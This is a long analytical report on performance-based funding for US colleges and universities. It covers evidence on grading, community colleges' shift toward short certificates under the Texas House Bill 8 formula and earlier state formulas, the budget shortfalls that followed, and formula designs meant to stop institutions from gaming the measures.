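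Without such data, the lack of proof that standards fell is weak evidence that they held steady. Suppose the two possibilities start out equally likely, and studies have a 5 percent chance of finding a fall that didn't happen. If the studies had a 90 percent chance of detecting a real fall, finding nothing would reduce the probability of a fall from 50 to about 10 percent. If they had only a 10 percent chance, finding nothing would reduce it to about 49 percent. Research on grading under performance funding is much closer to the second case.

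The flat graduation rates at universities are better evidence. In Denning and colleagues' data, a first-year GPA one point higher went with a graduation rate 16 to 30 percentage points higher, depending on the students and the method. Favero and Rutherford's estimates for base models suggest that an average gain in the graduation rate of more than about 0.6 percentage points is unlikely. Together, these figures suggest that the policy raised university GPAs by no more than about 0.04 points on average, unless something else was holding graduation down. The calculation is rough, and it averages states with large stakes and states with almost none. It also leaves out community colleges, where staff worried most about standards, and any loss of learning among students who would have graduated anyway.

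## Awarding quicker credentials, and the Texas formula since 2023

A community college can also raise its credential count by awarding shorter credentials, without making any course easier. An associate degree normally takes two years of full-time study, while a short certificate takes less than a year, and some take only a few weeks. Many state formulas pay for both.

### Why a college would choose certificates

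When a formula pays for several results, a college earns the most by pursuing whichever costs it least per dollar of state money. Li and Kennedy (2018), in *Performance Funding Policy Effects on Community College Outcomes*, found that all but three state formulas paid a community college as much for a certificate as for an associate degree. If that payment is $1,000, and a degree requires 60 credits and a certificate 15, the college earns about $17 per credit taught toward a degree and $67 per credit taught toward a certificate.

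Paying four times as much for the degree would close that gap only if every student finished. Suppose half of the degree students leave halfway through their program, but only a fifth of the certificate students do. The college would then teach 90 credits for every degree it awards and about 17 for every certificate, so it would have to earn more than five times as much for a degree, and it would still wait longer for the money.

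Some certificates cost a college almost nothing to award, because a student halfway to an associate degree may already have taken every required course. The college can collect an extra payment by issuing the certificate, and the student may benefit from having a credential to show an employer. But Li and Kennedy point out that some students who meant to earn a degree may stop once they have the certificate.

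In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a teacher neglects creative thinking because the tests don't measure it. A state can count certificates as easily as degrees, so the problem here is how much it pays for each.

### Washington, Ohio and Tennessee

Washington's community colleges responded to a small financial incentive. In 2007 the state began giving them points when students reached milestones, such as earning 15 credits, passing college-level math or completing a credential. The points determined the allocation of less than 1 percent of the system's operating budget. *Evaluating the Impacts of “New” Performance Funding in Higher Education* (Hillman, Tandberg and Fryar, 2015) compared the state's 31 colleges with colleges in states that had no such policy, using data from 2002 to 2012.

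After the policy began, Washington's colleges awarded 2.4 more short certificates per 100 full-time-equivalent students relative to colleges elsewhere in the West, and 1.5 more relative to colleges with similar past results. Both increases are large compared with the Washington colleges' average of 7.8 over the whole period. But the estimate relative to colleges in neighboring states was only 0.2, which could easily be chance.

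Long certificates fell by about one per 100 students in every comparison. Associate degrees didn't change on average, but they rose in 2011 and 2012 in two of the three comparisons. A longer study might therefore have found a benefit.

A small incentive could have this effect because short certificates were easy to add, since colleges didn't need the state board's approval for new ones. A 2010 report by the board said that colleges had also become more diligent about issuing certificates to students who had completed the requirements. This raises the count without teaching students anything more. The report also said that colleges were dividing long certificates into shorter modules. Hillman and colleagues suspect that some students then left with a short certificate instead of finishing the long one.

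The formula may not be the only cause of the increase in certificates. Boeing opened a large training program with 12-week courses at Edmonds Community College, and the college's certificates increased fivefold between 2007 and 2012. Accounts differ on what students gained. According to Li and Kennedy, an internal study by the state board found that most of the growth was in fields leading to higher-wage jobs. Hillman and colleagues report that the short certificate that grew most, by 84 percent, was for nursing assistants, whose median pay was about $17,000 a year.

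In December 2012 Washington stopped giving points for short certificates unless they led to middle- or higher-wage jobs or to a more advanced credential. Matsudaira, Welch and colleagues (2026) found in *Anticipating Workforce Pell* that certificates from the state's public two-year colleges peaked at more than 15,000 in 2016 and fell to about 6,700 in 2023, while associate degrees fell by about a fifth. The stricter rule may have contributed to the decline, but the peak came more than three years after the rule changed, and the pandemic also reduced enrollment.

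The study of Ohio and Tennessee found a clear rise in certificates only in Tennessee, which fits what the two states paid for. Research for Action's *Measuring the Effects of Outcomes-Based Funding on Certificate Production* (2019) lists Ohio as paying nothing for short certificates, while Tennessee set no minimum length and counted some that required a single credit. However, Li (2018), in *Lessons Learned*, says that certificates rose in Ohio too, contrary to Inside Higher Ed's account of the same research. Tennessee adjusted its incentive for short certificates in its 2015–2020 formula.

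Li and Kennedy looked for the same pattern nationally, in data on 751 two-year colleges from 1990 to 2013. On average, performance funding had no detectable effect on short certificates, longer certificates or associate degrees. But under the strongest policies, which put at least a quarter of base funding at stake for two or more consecutive years, short certificates rose by 37 percent and associate degrees fell by 17.7 percent. Policies with 5 to 25 percent at stake were associated with a 71 percent rise in short certificates, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

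At an average college, those changes under the strongest policies would mean about 52 more short certificates and 95 fewer associate degrees. Under a formula that paid the same for both, a college that made this exchange would have received less performance money but had less teaching to do. The fall in degrees also began in the policy's first year, when most of the students about to graduate had enrolled before the policy started. Something besides the pursuit of quicker credentials was probably reducing the number of degrees. Li and Kennedy acknowledge that their results may not be causal, and that they can't separate the effect of the amount of money at stake from the effects of the strongest policies' other features.

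### What a short certificate is worth

If short certificates raised earnings as much as degrees did, a state might be glad to have more of them. Li and Kennedy summarize studies from four states, which mostly compare people who earned a credential with students who took courses but earned none:

| State | Short certificate, women | Short certificate, men | Associate degree, women | Associate degree, men |
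|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | −2.8% | No effect | +6.3% | +2.1% |
| Michigan | No gain | No gain | +39% | +13% |
| Kentucky | +7% | +5% | +56% | +24% |
| North Carolina | −$347 a quarter | −$279 a quarter | +61% | +25% |

Degrees did better in every state, but they also take longer. If a short certificate takes half a year, the Kentucky figures per year of study are about 10 percent for the certificate and 12 percent for the degree among men, and 14 and 28 percent among women. A certificate may have been a sensible choice for a man in Kentucky who had only six months to spare, but a woman who gave up a degree for one lost a great deal.

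Earnings also differ widely between fields, which averages don't show. In Washington, men with short certificates in protective services, such as policing or firefighting, earned 22 percent more. Research for Action notes that men with certificates in electronics earn more than 65 percent of men with associate degrees. It also reports that men with short certificates in the Michigan study gained $5,200 a year, while Li and Kennedy report no gain. The two summaries may use different definitions of "short". For that study, Li and Kennedy used it to mean less than one semester.

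Research for Action argues that certificates vary too much for general conclusions about performance funding. A short certificate takes 1 to 24 credits in Tennessee and 18 to 29 in Indiana. The main studies record whether a state pays for certificates but not which ones. Nationally, certificates at public institutions also grew by 58 percent between 2007–08 and 2016–17, compared with 49 percent for associate degrees.

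These are good reasons to doubt the exact size of the estimates and to avoid paying a single rate for every certificate. Under a single rate, a college can earn as much from a certificate that employers ignore as from one in electronics.

### House Bill 8

Texas changed its formula after much of this research appeared, and tried to pay only for credentials that justify their cost. *Rewiring Community College Finance* (Atkins, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Atkins works for Texas 2036, a nonprofit policy group that helped lead the coalition behind the new law and built a simulator that the state's finance commission used to try out possible formulas. Its counts come from state data and are probably sound, but the group has an interest in presenting the results as a success.

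The old formula divided a fixed pool of money, about 79 percent of it by hours of instruction and 17 percent by points for student milestones. House Bill 8, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2023, tied about 95 percent of funding to results. The other 5 percent goes to colleges whose local tax base is too small to cover their basic costs.

A college now earns a set dollar amount for each "credential of value" it awards and each student who transfers to a university after earning at least 15 credits. It also earns money when a high school student takes its courses, an arrangement called dual credit, and completes 15 credits that count toward a degree or job credential. The state pays more for credentials in high-demand fields and for results achieved by low-income students, those aged 25 or over, and those who arrived unprepared for college work.

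The state gave colleges some protection at first. In fiscal year 2024, it paid them for results from 2020 to 2022. It also guaranteed that no college would receive less formula money in 2024 or 2025 than in 2023. From 2025, the calculation also included the current year's results.

The formula rewards a college for giving one student several awards. According to the Texas Higher Education Coordinating Board's *Community College Finance Frequently Asked Questions*, a student might earn a short occupational award in the fall, finish an associate degree in the spring and start at a public university that summer. If each step qualifies, the college receives three payments in one year. Occupational awards can be as short as five credits in high-demand fields and nine in others. The board pays only once for short awards that share teaching hours, but otherwise sets almost no limit on the number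 of payments per student.

### What the colleges produced

Texas community colleges awarded about 98,400 credentials in the 2023 fiscal year and about 121,700 in 2025. Atkins gives the increase as 22.3 percent, although it is nearly 24 percent when calculated from those totals. Forty-three of the state's 50 college districts awarded more credentials than before.

Certificates made up about 53 percent of the overall growth and 74 percent of the growth in high-demand fields. In those fields, certificates rose by 39.6 percent over the two years, while associate degrees rose by 9.3 percent. The colleges therefore responded to the state's request for workers in those fields mainly with shorter programs, much as Sultana's study of payments for STEM credentials would suggest.

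But Texas community colleges as a group awarded more degrees as well as more certificates. In 2025 alone, associate degrees rose by 12.2 percent, and bachelor's degrees, which some of the colleges offer, rose by 32.3 percent from a small base. In the studies of Washington, Ohio and Tennessee, by contrast, associate degrees stayed roughly flat.

These figures count awards, and one student can earn several. Students who completed anything in 2024 received about 1.9 awards on average, up from 1.75 in 2014. If 10,000 students earn 19,000 awards one year and 10,000 students earn 22,000 the next, the formula can pay for 3,000 more results even though the number of students earning credentials hasn't changed. The average was rising well before House Bill 8, but the law gives colleges a reason to keep raising it. Atkins recommends tracking the number of students as well as the number of awards.

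Payments for transfers, by contrast, fell from about $332 million in 2024 to $263 million in 2025. That would be expected if colleges were concentrating on quicker results, because a transfer takes longer and depends on a university admitting the student. Atkins suggests that the formula may need more time to affect transfers. A rule change could also be responsible. The board used to count the same dual-credit hours toward both the dual-credit and transfer payments but no longer does. If that change took effect between the two years, transfer payments could have fallen even if just as many students transferred.

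### Which credentials have value

House Bill 8 left the board to decide which credentials were valuable enough to pay for. Under the board's April 2024 rules, a credential qualified if its graduates' total earnings overtook those of the median Texas high school graduate within ten years, after subtracting the cost of studying and the wages they gave up to do it.

This test was easy to pass, especially for a short program. Suppose a high school graduate earns $26,000 a year, or $260,000 over ten years, and a certificate costs $5,000 in tuition and lost wages. If the certificate's graduates earn $26,600 a year, they make $266,000 over ten years, or $261,000 after the cost. The certificate qualifies even though its graduates earn only about 2 percent more than high school graduates. Atkins reports that nearly all credentials qualified under these rules.

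The Texas Legislature tightened the test in 2025 with Senate Bill 1786, *An Act relating to public higher education*. Graduates must now also earn at least a "self-sufficient wage", which the board set at $30,000 a year, so the certificate in the example would fail. That figure is the median across the state's 254 counties, with each county counted equally regardless of population. Weighting the counties by population would have given about $36,800. The board may still approve credentials in education and health care that fail the test if the state needs the workers.

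The new test applied to associate degrees from the 2025–26 academic year but won't apply to certificates until 2027–28. Atkins explains that the state needs time to collect better data on short programs. Until then, an associate degree has to pass a harder test than a certificate does, which gives a college that wants to be sure of payment one more reason to prefer certificates.

Colleges will also have a say in the standard, because their association leads the task force drafting recommendations for short credentials. The association has expertise that the state needs, but its members will earn more if the standard is lenient.

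Even the stricter test measures how much graduates earn rather than how much the credential added to their earnings. An electrician who already earns $60,000 and takes a nine-credit course would count as a success whether or not the course led to a raise. A college could therefore pass by recruiting people who already have good jobs, which is another form of selective admission. The task force's stated aims include "measurable earnings gains", and comparing pay before and after the course would help measure them.

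Federal policy now also makes short programs more attractive. A 2025 law extended Pell Grants to programs of 8 to 14 weeks, though Matsudaira and colleagues explain that a program qualifies only once at least 70 percent of its students finish and 70 percent find jobs.

### More results than the state had budgeted for

Because the state pays a set price per result, its bill grows when colleges produce more results. In fiscal year 2025, colleges earned about $89.5 million more than lawmakers had budgeted, and the legislature paid the difference. In February 2026 the board delayed payments because the 2025 results had again exceeded its projections. It later released the money and announced about $106 million more.

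In July 2026 the board instead reduced every college's payment proportionately for the 2027 fiscal year, because it could distribute only about $1.2 billion before the next legislative session. It also cut the premiums for low-income and adult students. The Texas Tribune reported that nearly a dozen colleges faced a drop in state money of at least 15 percent, and that three faced a drop of at least 20 percent. Paris Junior College expected to lose $1.4 million in a year when its enrollment had grown by 20 percent.

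A board official told senators that growth had "vastly exceeded" expectations. The board had made that more likely by assuming, when it projected results for its 2025 payments, that no type of result would grow by more than 10 percent in a year. Certificates grew by 24.2 percent that year.

When the state cuts payments proportionately, colleges are again dividing a shared pool instead of earning a set price for each result. Each additional result lowers the price paid for all the others, and colleges that improve at the same rate gain nothing. Supporters of House Bill 8 had criticized the old formula for this same problem, because a college could improve and still lose money when others improved faster.

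The cuts give an individual college little reason to limit how many credentials it awards. One more certificate still brings in money, and other colleges bear most of the resulting fall in the price. A college that awarded fewer credentials to save the state money would lose part of its share.

Uncertain payments are more likely to change how colleges invest. The chancellor of North Central Texas College told senators that he was freezing positions because of a $4.5 million shortfall. Brenda Hellyer, who leads San Jacinto College, expected the shortfall to affect advising. Another chancellor said that his system spent the new money only on things it could "cut essentially overnight". (The Texas Tribune attributes the remark to Mike Flores of the Alamo Colleges, and Higher Ed Dive to Mario Castillo of Lone Star College.)

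Hiring advisers and full-time professors might help more students finish a degree, but a college must pay them for years before it sees the results. A short certificate can bring in money the same year. If a college expects the state to pay 15 percent less for every result two years from now, a student who starts an associate degree today is worth 15 percent less to it, while one who will finish a certificate this spring is worth as much as before. By making its future payments less certain, the state may have strengthened the incentive to award quick credentials. None of the college leaders said they were responding this way, so this is an inference from the incentives they face.

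Smaller premiums also give colleges less financial incentive to help low-income and adult students, who often need more support to finish. The Texas director of Education Trust, an advocacy group, worried about the precedent of cutting the premiums so early. Colleges that had expanded services for these students because of the premiums learned that the state could reduce them after the colleges had spent the money.

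The state can reply that it never promised unlimited funds. The board stated in its published guidance that all payments were subject to legislative appropriations, and Senate Bill 1786 allowed it to use emergency rules to adjust the formulas to fit the budget. Formula funding had also grown from $1.8 billion to about $2.4 billion per two-year budget, according to Higher Ed Dive.

In July the colleges' association was asking lawmakers to cover the shortfall in the session that begins in January 2027, as lawmakers did in 2025. State leaders had told agencies to cut spending by 3 percent. If the legislature pays, colleges may come to treat a shortfall as a late payment, but if it doesn't, they will have good reason to doubt from then on that the state will pay its published prices in full.

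### How much of the increase came from the formula

Texas colleges responded so strongly on paper that the state ran short of money, whereas most earlier studies found little or no effect. But nobody has yet compared Texas with similar states that kept their old formulas, and there are other reasons why credentials might have risen. Dividing each year's total by the number of students enrolled that fall helps to narrow them down:

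| Fiscal year | Credentials | Students enrolled in the fall | Credentials per 1,000 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 125,871 | 737,987 | 171 |
| 2022 | 95,216 | 656,335 | 145 |
| 2023 | about 98,400 | 677,398 | 145 |
| 2025 | about 121,700 | 701,234 | 174 |

Enrollment growth explains only a small part of the increase, since credentials per student rose by about a fifth after 2023. But the 2025 total was still below the 2019 total, and credentials per student were only slightly higher than in 2019. The pandemic could have caused a fall and recovery like this under any formula. Fewer students enrolled in 2020 and 2021, so fewer were ready to finish in 2022 and 2023, and the larger classes that followed would have begun to finish by 2025.

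The timing fits either explanation. Every type of credential grew by at least 12.2 percent in 2025, so at least 13,000 of the roughly 23,000 additional credentials came in the law's second year. Colleges may have needed a year to respond to the formula, or the recovery may have been speeding up.

Slaughter and Ortagus report that the legislature also tied a 23 percent increase in community college funding to the new formula, and that such a large increase would probably not have passed under the old one. Some of the additional credentials may therefore come from colleges having more money. House Bill 8 also made dual-credit courses free for low-income high school students. Dual-credit enrollment rose by 20 percent in two years, and some of these students leave high school with an associate degree.

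Better record-keeping may also have contributed. The new formula pays for a wider range of credentials than the old one, so colleges have more reason to issue and report awards that students earned but never received, as Washington's colleges did.

The growth in associate and bachelor's degrees is the best evidence of real improvement, because those awards are the hardest to produce quickly. The argument that colleges gamed the formula depends mostly on the certificates, and nobody can judge it without knowing what the certificates are worth. Nearly all of them qualified under a test that a 2 percent raise could satisfy, so qualifying is weak evidence of their value.

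By July 2025 the research organization MDRC had begun studying the Texas formula. To separate the formula's effect from the recovery after the pandemic, researchers would need to compare Texas with states that had no new formula. They would also need to count both students and awards, and to follow certificate holders long enough to see whether their pay rose.

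## Formula designs meant to prevent gaming

Most states that pay universities for results also pay extra when disadvantaged students enroll or graduate, so that a university gains less by turning them away. Rosinger and colleagues counted 21 states that were paying four-year universities for results in 2019. Nineteen had a measure for low-income students, 14 had one for racial minorities, and eight had one for adults.

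### How large a premium has to be

A premium removes the financial reason to prefer one applicant over another if both bring in the same money on average. That requires:

premium = (well-prepared student's chance of graduating ÷ less-prepared student's chance) − 1

In the example of 1,000 students, well-prepared entrants had a 70 percent chance of graduating and less-prepared entrants had a 40 percent chance. If the state pays $10,000 per graduate, a well-prepared entrant is worth $7,000 to the college on average and a less-prepared one $4,000. To make them worth the same, the state has to pay $17,500 for each less-prepared graduate, a premium of 75 percent. If each less-prepared entrant needs $1,000 of extra tutoring, the premium has to be 100 percent.

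A premium offsets only the incentive that the formula creates. A university that wants higher test scores to improve its ranking still has a reason to turn away students with low scores.

States also pay premiums for students in categories such as low income, which only partly predict who will graduate. Suppose the 400 less-prepared students all qualify, but half have a 50 percent chance of graduating and half have a 30 percent chance. With the 75 percent premium, the college can expect $8,750 for each stronger student and $5,250 for each weaker one, which widens the gap between them from $2,000 to $3,500. The college now has a reason to seek out the stronger disadvantaged students, but it still does best by avoiding the weaker ones.

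Kentucky pays its universities a large premium for degrees earned by low-income students. According to the Kentucky Council on Postsecondary Education's *Overview of Kentucky’s Performance Funding Model* (2026), the state distributes 9 percent of the universities' formula money by their shares of all bachelor's degrees and another 8 percent by their shares of degrees earned by low-income students. Even if every graduate had a low income, the premium would be 89 percent of the basic payment for a degree. Many graduates don't, so the 8 percent is divided among fewer degrees and the premium for each is higher. But another 45 percent of the money depends on credits earned and progress toward a degree, and that part includes no premium for low-income students.

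### Whether premiums have worked

The evidence on how premiums affect enrollment is contradictory. Rosinger and colleagues summarize two studies from 2018. Gándara and Rutherford found that premiums raised the shares of Hispanic and low-income students but lowered the share of Black students. Kelchen found that premiums raised the share of Black students and had no effect on other minority groups or on Pell Grant recipients.

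Rosinger and colleagues then tested whether premiums for minority, low-income or adult students raised enrollment in those groups. Across all universities, none of the premiums did. At the most selective universities, the number of students with federal grants fell even in states that paid a premium for low-income students, though this result depended on which other factors the researchers adjusted for.

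Slaughter and Ortagus are more favorable, concluding that premiums can preserve access for students with lower chances of finishing and recommending that states consider them. Both accounts could be right, since premiums could prevent a loss in access without producing a gain. One result from Rosinger and colleagues fits this reading. At minority-serving institutions, minority enrollment fell under formulas that had no premium for minority students. Across all universities, however, there was no detectable loss even in states without premiums, so there may have been no loss for premiums to prevent.

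Premiums may improve graduation more than admission. In a 2023 national analysis, Ortagus and colleagues linked them to more bachelor's degrees for adults, but not for minority students.

States can also change which students count toward funding premiums. Kentucky's legislature ordered a new definition of "underrepresented students" in 2024, and a working group replaced racial minorities with first-generation students in the definition. A university that had expanded its support for minority students to earn the old premium would now be paid only for those whose parents had not completed college.

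### Adjusting for intake and mission

A state could pay each college only for graduates beyond the number predicted from the school grades, test scores and family income of all its entrants, instead of paying premiums for a few categories of student. This would remove the reward for replacing less-prepared students with well-prepared ones.

The adjustment gives the college an incentive to have its students classified as less prepared. If it could reclassify 100 well-prepared entrants this way, perhaps through its own placement test, the prediction would fall by 30 graduates. At $10,000 per graduate, the college would earn $300,000 more for teaching the same students in the same way. The state can avoid this by using only records that the college doesn't create, such as scores on a national entrance test, but many community college students have never taken one.

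There is little evidence on whether intake adjustment works. The national studies classify policies by features such as how much money is at stake and whether the policies include premiums, so they don't isolate the effect of adjusting for intake.

Kentucky uses a simpler adjustment for its community colleges. The state sets aside 10 percent of their base operating funds and divides it using an index of local unemployment, poverty and labor force participation. A college can't increase its share by choosing different students, because the index doesn't depend on whom it enrolls. For the same reason, the adjustment compensates colleges in poor areas but gives them no added incentive to admit less-prepared applicants.

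Mission weights account for differences in the work colleges do. Kentucky's university formula has no measure for graduate degrees or research, so it gives more weight to a research university's other results. The officials who designed the formula set these weights so that it would treat research and regional universities equally in the first year. That was a reasonable way to get agreement, but the weights therefore partly reflect how the state divided its money before.

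Florida lets each university's board choose one of its own measures. Bowers, in *Aligning State Higher Education Funding with Student Outcomes*, reports that Florida State University chose the number of bachelor's graduates who had passed a class in entrepreneurship. This measure may suit the university's mission, but the university teaches the class, decides who passes and could require every student to take it.

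### Paying for improvement

If a state pays for high graduation rates, a college with many poorly prepared students will look bad. Colorado avoids this by comparing each university with its own past. A university can still raise its figure by selecting better students, but it no longer earns money every year just because it has always had strong applicants.

Paying colleges for improvement creates a problem when the baseline is the previous year's result. Suppose a college can raise its graduation rate from 50 to 54 percent by hiring advisers, and the state pays $100,000 for each point gained over the previous year. The college receives $400,000 once but must keep paying the advisers every year to hold the rate at 54. If it lets the rate fall back to 50 and raises it again, it receives another $400,000. The state could instead pay $25,000 a year for every point above a fixed baseline of 50.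 The college would then earn $100,000 a year for as long as it kept the rate at 54.

Improvement is also harder to measure than level. A one-year change is the difference between two results, each affected by luck, so its error variance is twice that of a single result if luck is independent from year to year. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, with the other terms set at 1, doubling the variance from 1 to 2 lowers the best rate of pay from one half to one third.

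### Averaging several years

Averaging has the opposite effect. The average of three independent years has a third of the variance of a single year, which raises the best rate of pay in the same formula from one half to three quarters. Averaging also gives colleges less reason to hurry or delay awards to hit a target in a particular year. However, a college waits three years to receive the full benefit of an improvement.

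Overlapping averages can mislead when a state uses them to measure progress. If a college's graduation rate was 44 percent in 2021 and 50 percent in each of the next three years, its average rises from 48 percent for 2021–23 to 50 percent for 2022–24. The college appears to be improving, but its rate hasn't changed since 2022, and the average rose only because 2021 dropped out. This matters for current formulas because many three-year averages have recently included years affected by the pandemic.

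### Floors, pools and Western Kentucky's complaint

Kentucky shows what happens when a state divides a fixed pool and also protects colleges against losses. For the first four years, the state added no new money, so one institution could gain only if another lost. Between 2017 and 2021, six of the nine institutions lost state funds. The state then guaranteed each institution its 2020–21 funding as a floor, and from 2022 it put substantial new money into the performance fund. Since then, the council's figures imply a payment of roughly this form:

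payment = share of results × (all universities' base + performance fund) − the university's own base

A university entitled to less than its base receives nothing from the fund but keeps its base, which acts as a floor. In 2025–26, the base and the fund together came to about $638.5 million. Western Kentucky University produced 11.2 percent of the weighted results, which entitled it to about $71.7 million. Its base was $66.2 million, so it was due about $5.4 million more. It received $5.3 million after a small deduction to cover the universities protected by the floor.

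A funding floor protects students from sudden cuts and relieves a struggling college of pressure that might lead it to game the formula, but it also removes the reward for small improvements. Kentucky State University, the state's historically Black university, received no performance money in any year from 2022–23 to 2026–27, although in the latest round it grew faster than the average university on six of the 11 measures. On the 2025–26 figures, it would have had to raise its share of results by about 5 percent to earn any. KyPolicy's *Kentucky public universities and community colleges serving more low income students* reported that Kentucky State also received none in 2020, along with Morehead State University and four community and technical colleges in eastern Kentucky.

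The subtraction can also produce payments unrelated to performance. The council estimates that $310,000 of the University of Kentucky's increase for 2026–27 resulted from a $500,000 cut to its budget. The smaller base put the university further below its share, and the formula replaced most of the cut.

Western Kentucky University objects to the pool itself. *WKU performance funding goes down for the fourth year* (Alcaraz-Monje, 2026) reports that the university's performance money fell to $4.4 million for 2026–27, or 4.9 percent of the performance money that went to universities. Western Kentucky blames the funding model, which it says favors the state's two major research universities, the University of Kentucky and the University of Louisville. Their combined share of the universities' performance money rose from 64 percent in 2022–23 to 72 percent in 2026–27.

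The council's figures support both sides. State money per student at Western Kentucky rose by $1,550 between 2016–17 and 2025–26, compared with $354 at the University of Kentucky, and the gap shrank from about $2,100 to $900. But falling enrollment caused part of that rise, and Western Kentucky's share of all state funds for educating students fell by half a percentage point over the decade to 2026–27. In the latest round, the University of Kentucky also beat the average growth rate on eight measures and Western Kentucky on four. The formula may therefore be rewarding better results, as its designers intended, or a university that had the money to produce them.

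*WKU's proposed budget for next year awaits approval* (Baumgardner and Alcaraz-Monje, 2026) puts Western Kentucky's budget at $405.1 million, so the amount in dispute, the latest fall of about $870,000, is a small share of it, at 0.2 percent. Larger losses do more damage, as the cuts in state funding for historically Black universities show. Such cuts could also compound, since a college with fewer advisers may get worse results and lose more money the next year.

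A fixed rate per result would end the competition between universities but expose the state to the kind of overspending Texas had with its community colleges. No study of either state has compared how colleges behave under the two arrangements.

### Paired measures in the Texas university proposal

Texas may extend performance-based funding to its public universities. The Texas Higher Education Coordinating Board's *University Performance Based Funding Report* (2026) proposes averaging three years of results and paying a fixed rate for each result. About 60 percent of the money would depend on degrees, and 40 percent on two measures of students' progress.

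Paying only for students who are still enrolled a year later (persistence) would reward "perpetual enrollment". Paying only for credit milestones, at 30, 60 and 90 credits, would put universities at a disadvantage if they have many part-time students, who take longer to reach them. The proposal would therefore pay for both, but cap the persistence rate at a quarter of the three milestone rates combined.

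The cap reduces the reward for slow progress without eliminating it. Suppose the milestones pay $1,000, $900 and $800, for a total of $2,700. The university can then earn up to $675 each time a student returns in the fall. A student who graduates in four years returns three times and brings in up to $4,725 before the degree. One who takes six years returns five times and brings in up to $6,075. The proposal also pays 10 to 40 percent extra for a degree completed with few unnecessary credits, but the university can still earn that bonus when a student graduates slowly, because it depends on credits rather than years.

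Pairing two measures helps most when gaming one lowers the other. Keeping students enrolled without teaching them much raises persistence but not credits, so pairing persistence with credit milestones is useful. But easier grading raises persistence, credits and the number of degrees, so pairing persistence with credits does nothing to discourage it.

The proposal pays for a bachelor's degree only if it passes a ten-year earnings test much like the one Texas first used for community colleges. Every bachelor's degree at the state's public universities already passes, though the test might stop a university from opening a very poor program. A university earns no more by raising its graduates' pay from barely adequate to good. Master's and doctoral degrees would all count until the board works out a test for them.

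A committee of 21 university officials developed the model. It recommended that the money come on top of existing funding, partly because a flat rate per degree would discourage expensive programs. It also recommended letting each university name one extra high-demand field, in which degrees would earn the university 25 percent more. A university could name a field in which it already has many graduates, as long as local employers need them.

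According to the board's report, the proposal would pay a premium when low-income students stay enrolled or reach a milestone, but not when they graduate. The Texas Tribune, however, reported that universities would get more for graduating Pell Grant recipients. The committee left out a degree premium because low-income students lagged less than the other groups it considered and about half of all students would qualify. One university system disagreed and wanted equal premiums for low-income, adult and underprepared students.

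Lawmakers would have to approve and fund the model in 2027. They would set each university's payment for the whole two-year budget from past results, so a sudden rise in degrees couldn't increase the state's bill partway through. This may prevent another shortfall like the one that led the board to cut community colleges' premiums the same day it endorsed the proposal. But universities would wait longer for their money, and the legislature could still lower the rates in the next session.

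### Hawaii pays out in full

UH News' *All 10 UH campuses secure 100% of performance funding totaling $6.2M* (September 2026) announced that the University of Hawaii system had awarded all of its performance money for the first time. Under the old rules, its campuses would have received 49 percent of it.

The system set aside $4.97 million for measured results, such as retention, graduation rates and alumni earnings. The campuses missed some of their targets and earned $3.80 million, or 76 percent. The system moved the remaining $1.17 million into a second pool, which rewards activities such as advising and support for first-year students, and paid that out in full. Unearned money from the first pool made up almost half of the second.

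An individual campus still had a reason to meet its targets, since it would recover only part of any money it missed. Honolulu Community College received about 16 percent of the second pool, so at that share it would get back 16 cents of each dollar it failed to earn. But the campuses as a group lost no money by falling short, and the headline figure of 100 percent does not measure how well they did.

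Targets can stop separating good performance from poor even without a second pool. If every campus passes, those just above the targets receive the same money as those far above them, and none gains by improving further. They may all pass because the policy has succeeded, because the targets were too low, or because campuses have learned to meet them without improving. Raising the targets would restore the incentive, but campuses that expect this have a reason not to exceed them by much. Paying for each additional result, as Texas proposes, avoids the problem because it sets no threshold.

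### Paying for graduates' wages

Texas bases all of its instruction and administration funding for Texas State Technical College, an open-admission vocational college, on former students' earnings. Bowers, who considers it a model for other states, explains the calculation. For each student who completed at least nine credits eight years before the budget period, the state takes the average annual wage over the five years after the student left and subtracts a full-time minimum wage of $15,080. It adds up the results and multiplies the total by the state's effective tax rate, by 2.5 for wider economic benefits, and by the college's share, usually about 36 percent. At a 7 percent tax rate and a 36 percent share, an extra $1,000 in a former student's average annual wage would bring the college $63.

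Tying funding to students' later pay prevents several kinds of gaming. Easier courses and extra certificates earn the college nothing unless they lead to better pay. Students who drop out after nine credits also count, so the college can't improve its figures by ignoring them.

The college closed programs whose graduates earned little, opened others that employers wanted, and gave more help with job searches. Over eight years, its former students' wages rose by 45 percent. Their median first-year earnings rose from about $2,300 below the average for the state's two-year colleges to above it. Earnings hardly changed for former students of the Lamar Institute of Technology, a similar college where they had started out about $13,000 higher.

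That comparison is encouraging, but it involves only two colleges and doesn't adjust for differences in their students or programs. Closing a low-wage program raises average earnings even if nobody becomes better off, because students who wanted that program may go elsewhere or not enroll. Enrollment did fall slightly, and tuition rose by 41 percent after inflation between 2015 and 2021. Because the formula subtracts the same minimum wage for everyone, the college also gets full credit for a student who already had a well-paid job.

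The eight-year delay makes the financial results hard to interpret. Bowers attributes the 45 percent growth in the college's state funding between 2014 and 2021, after inflation, mainly to its success in raising wages. But the payments for 2020 and 2021 depended on students who had earned their nine credits in 2012 and 2013, before the formula began paying in fiscal year 2014. The college had been preparing for the formula since about 2009 and could have helped some of these students, but most of what it did in response came too late to affect those payments. The delay also means that a president who improves a program may leave long before the college is paid for it.

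Bowers describes a national study that found performance-based funding may have raised earnings among former university students, but not among those from two-year colleges. Formulas with work-related measures did no better than those without. Few of those measures were like the Texas one, since only four states based funding on earnings in 2020. Wages are also a poor goal for programs in teaching or social work, which the state may want even though the jobs pay badly.

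### The designs compared

The designs with the strongest evidence come first.

| Design | What it discourages | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premiums | Turning away students in chosen groups | National comparisons: conflicting on enrollment, a gain in adults' degrees | Choosing the strongest students within each group |
| Payment on wages | Easier courses and credentials of little value | One college, without a controlled comparison | Closing low-wage programs; recruiting people who already earn well |
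| Floors on losses | Desperate measures by colleges facing cuts | Kentucky's payment records; no test of gaming | No reward for colleges well below the floor |
| Fixed pools or fixed rates | Overspending (pools); competition between colleges (rates) | Budget records from Kentucky and Texas; no comparison of behavior | Gains at other colleges' expense (pools); shortfalls (rates) |
| Weights for mission | Neglect of work the formula doesn't count | Kentucky's payment records, which both sides can cite | Bargaining over weights; choosing easy measures |
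| Multi-year averages | Timing awards to hit a target | Statistical reasoning | Apparent progress when a bad year drops out |
| Payment for improvement | Relying on an existing advantage | Reasoning only | Letting results fall and then raising them again |
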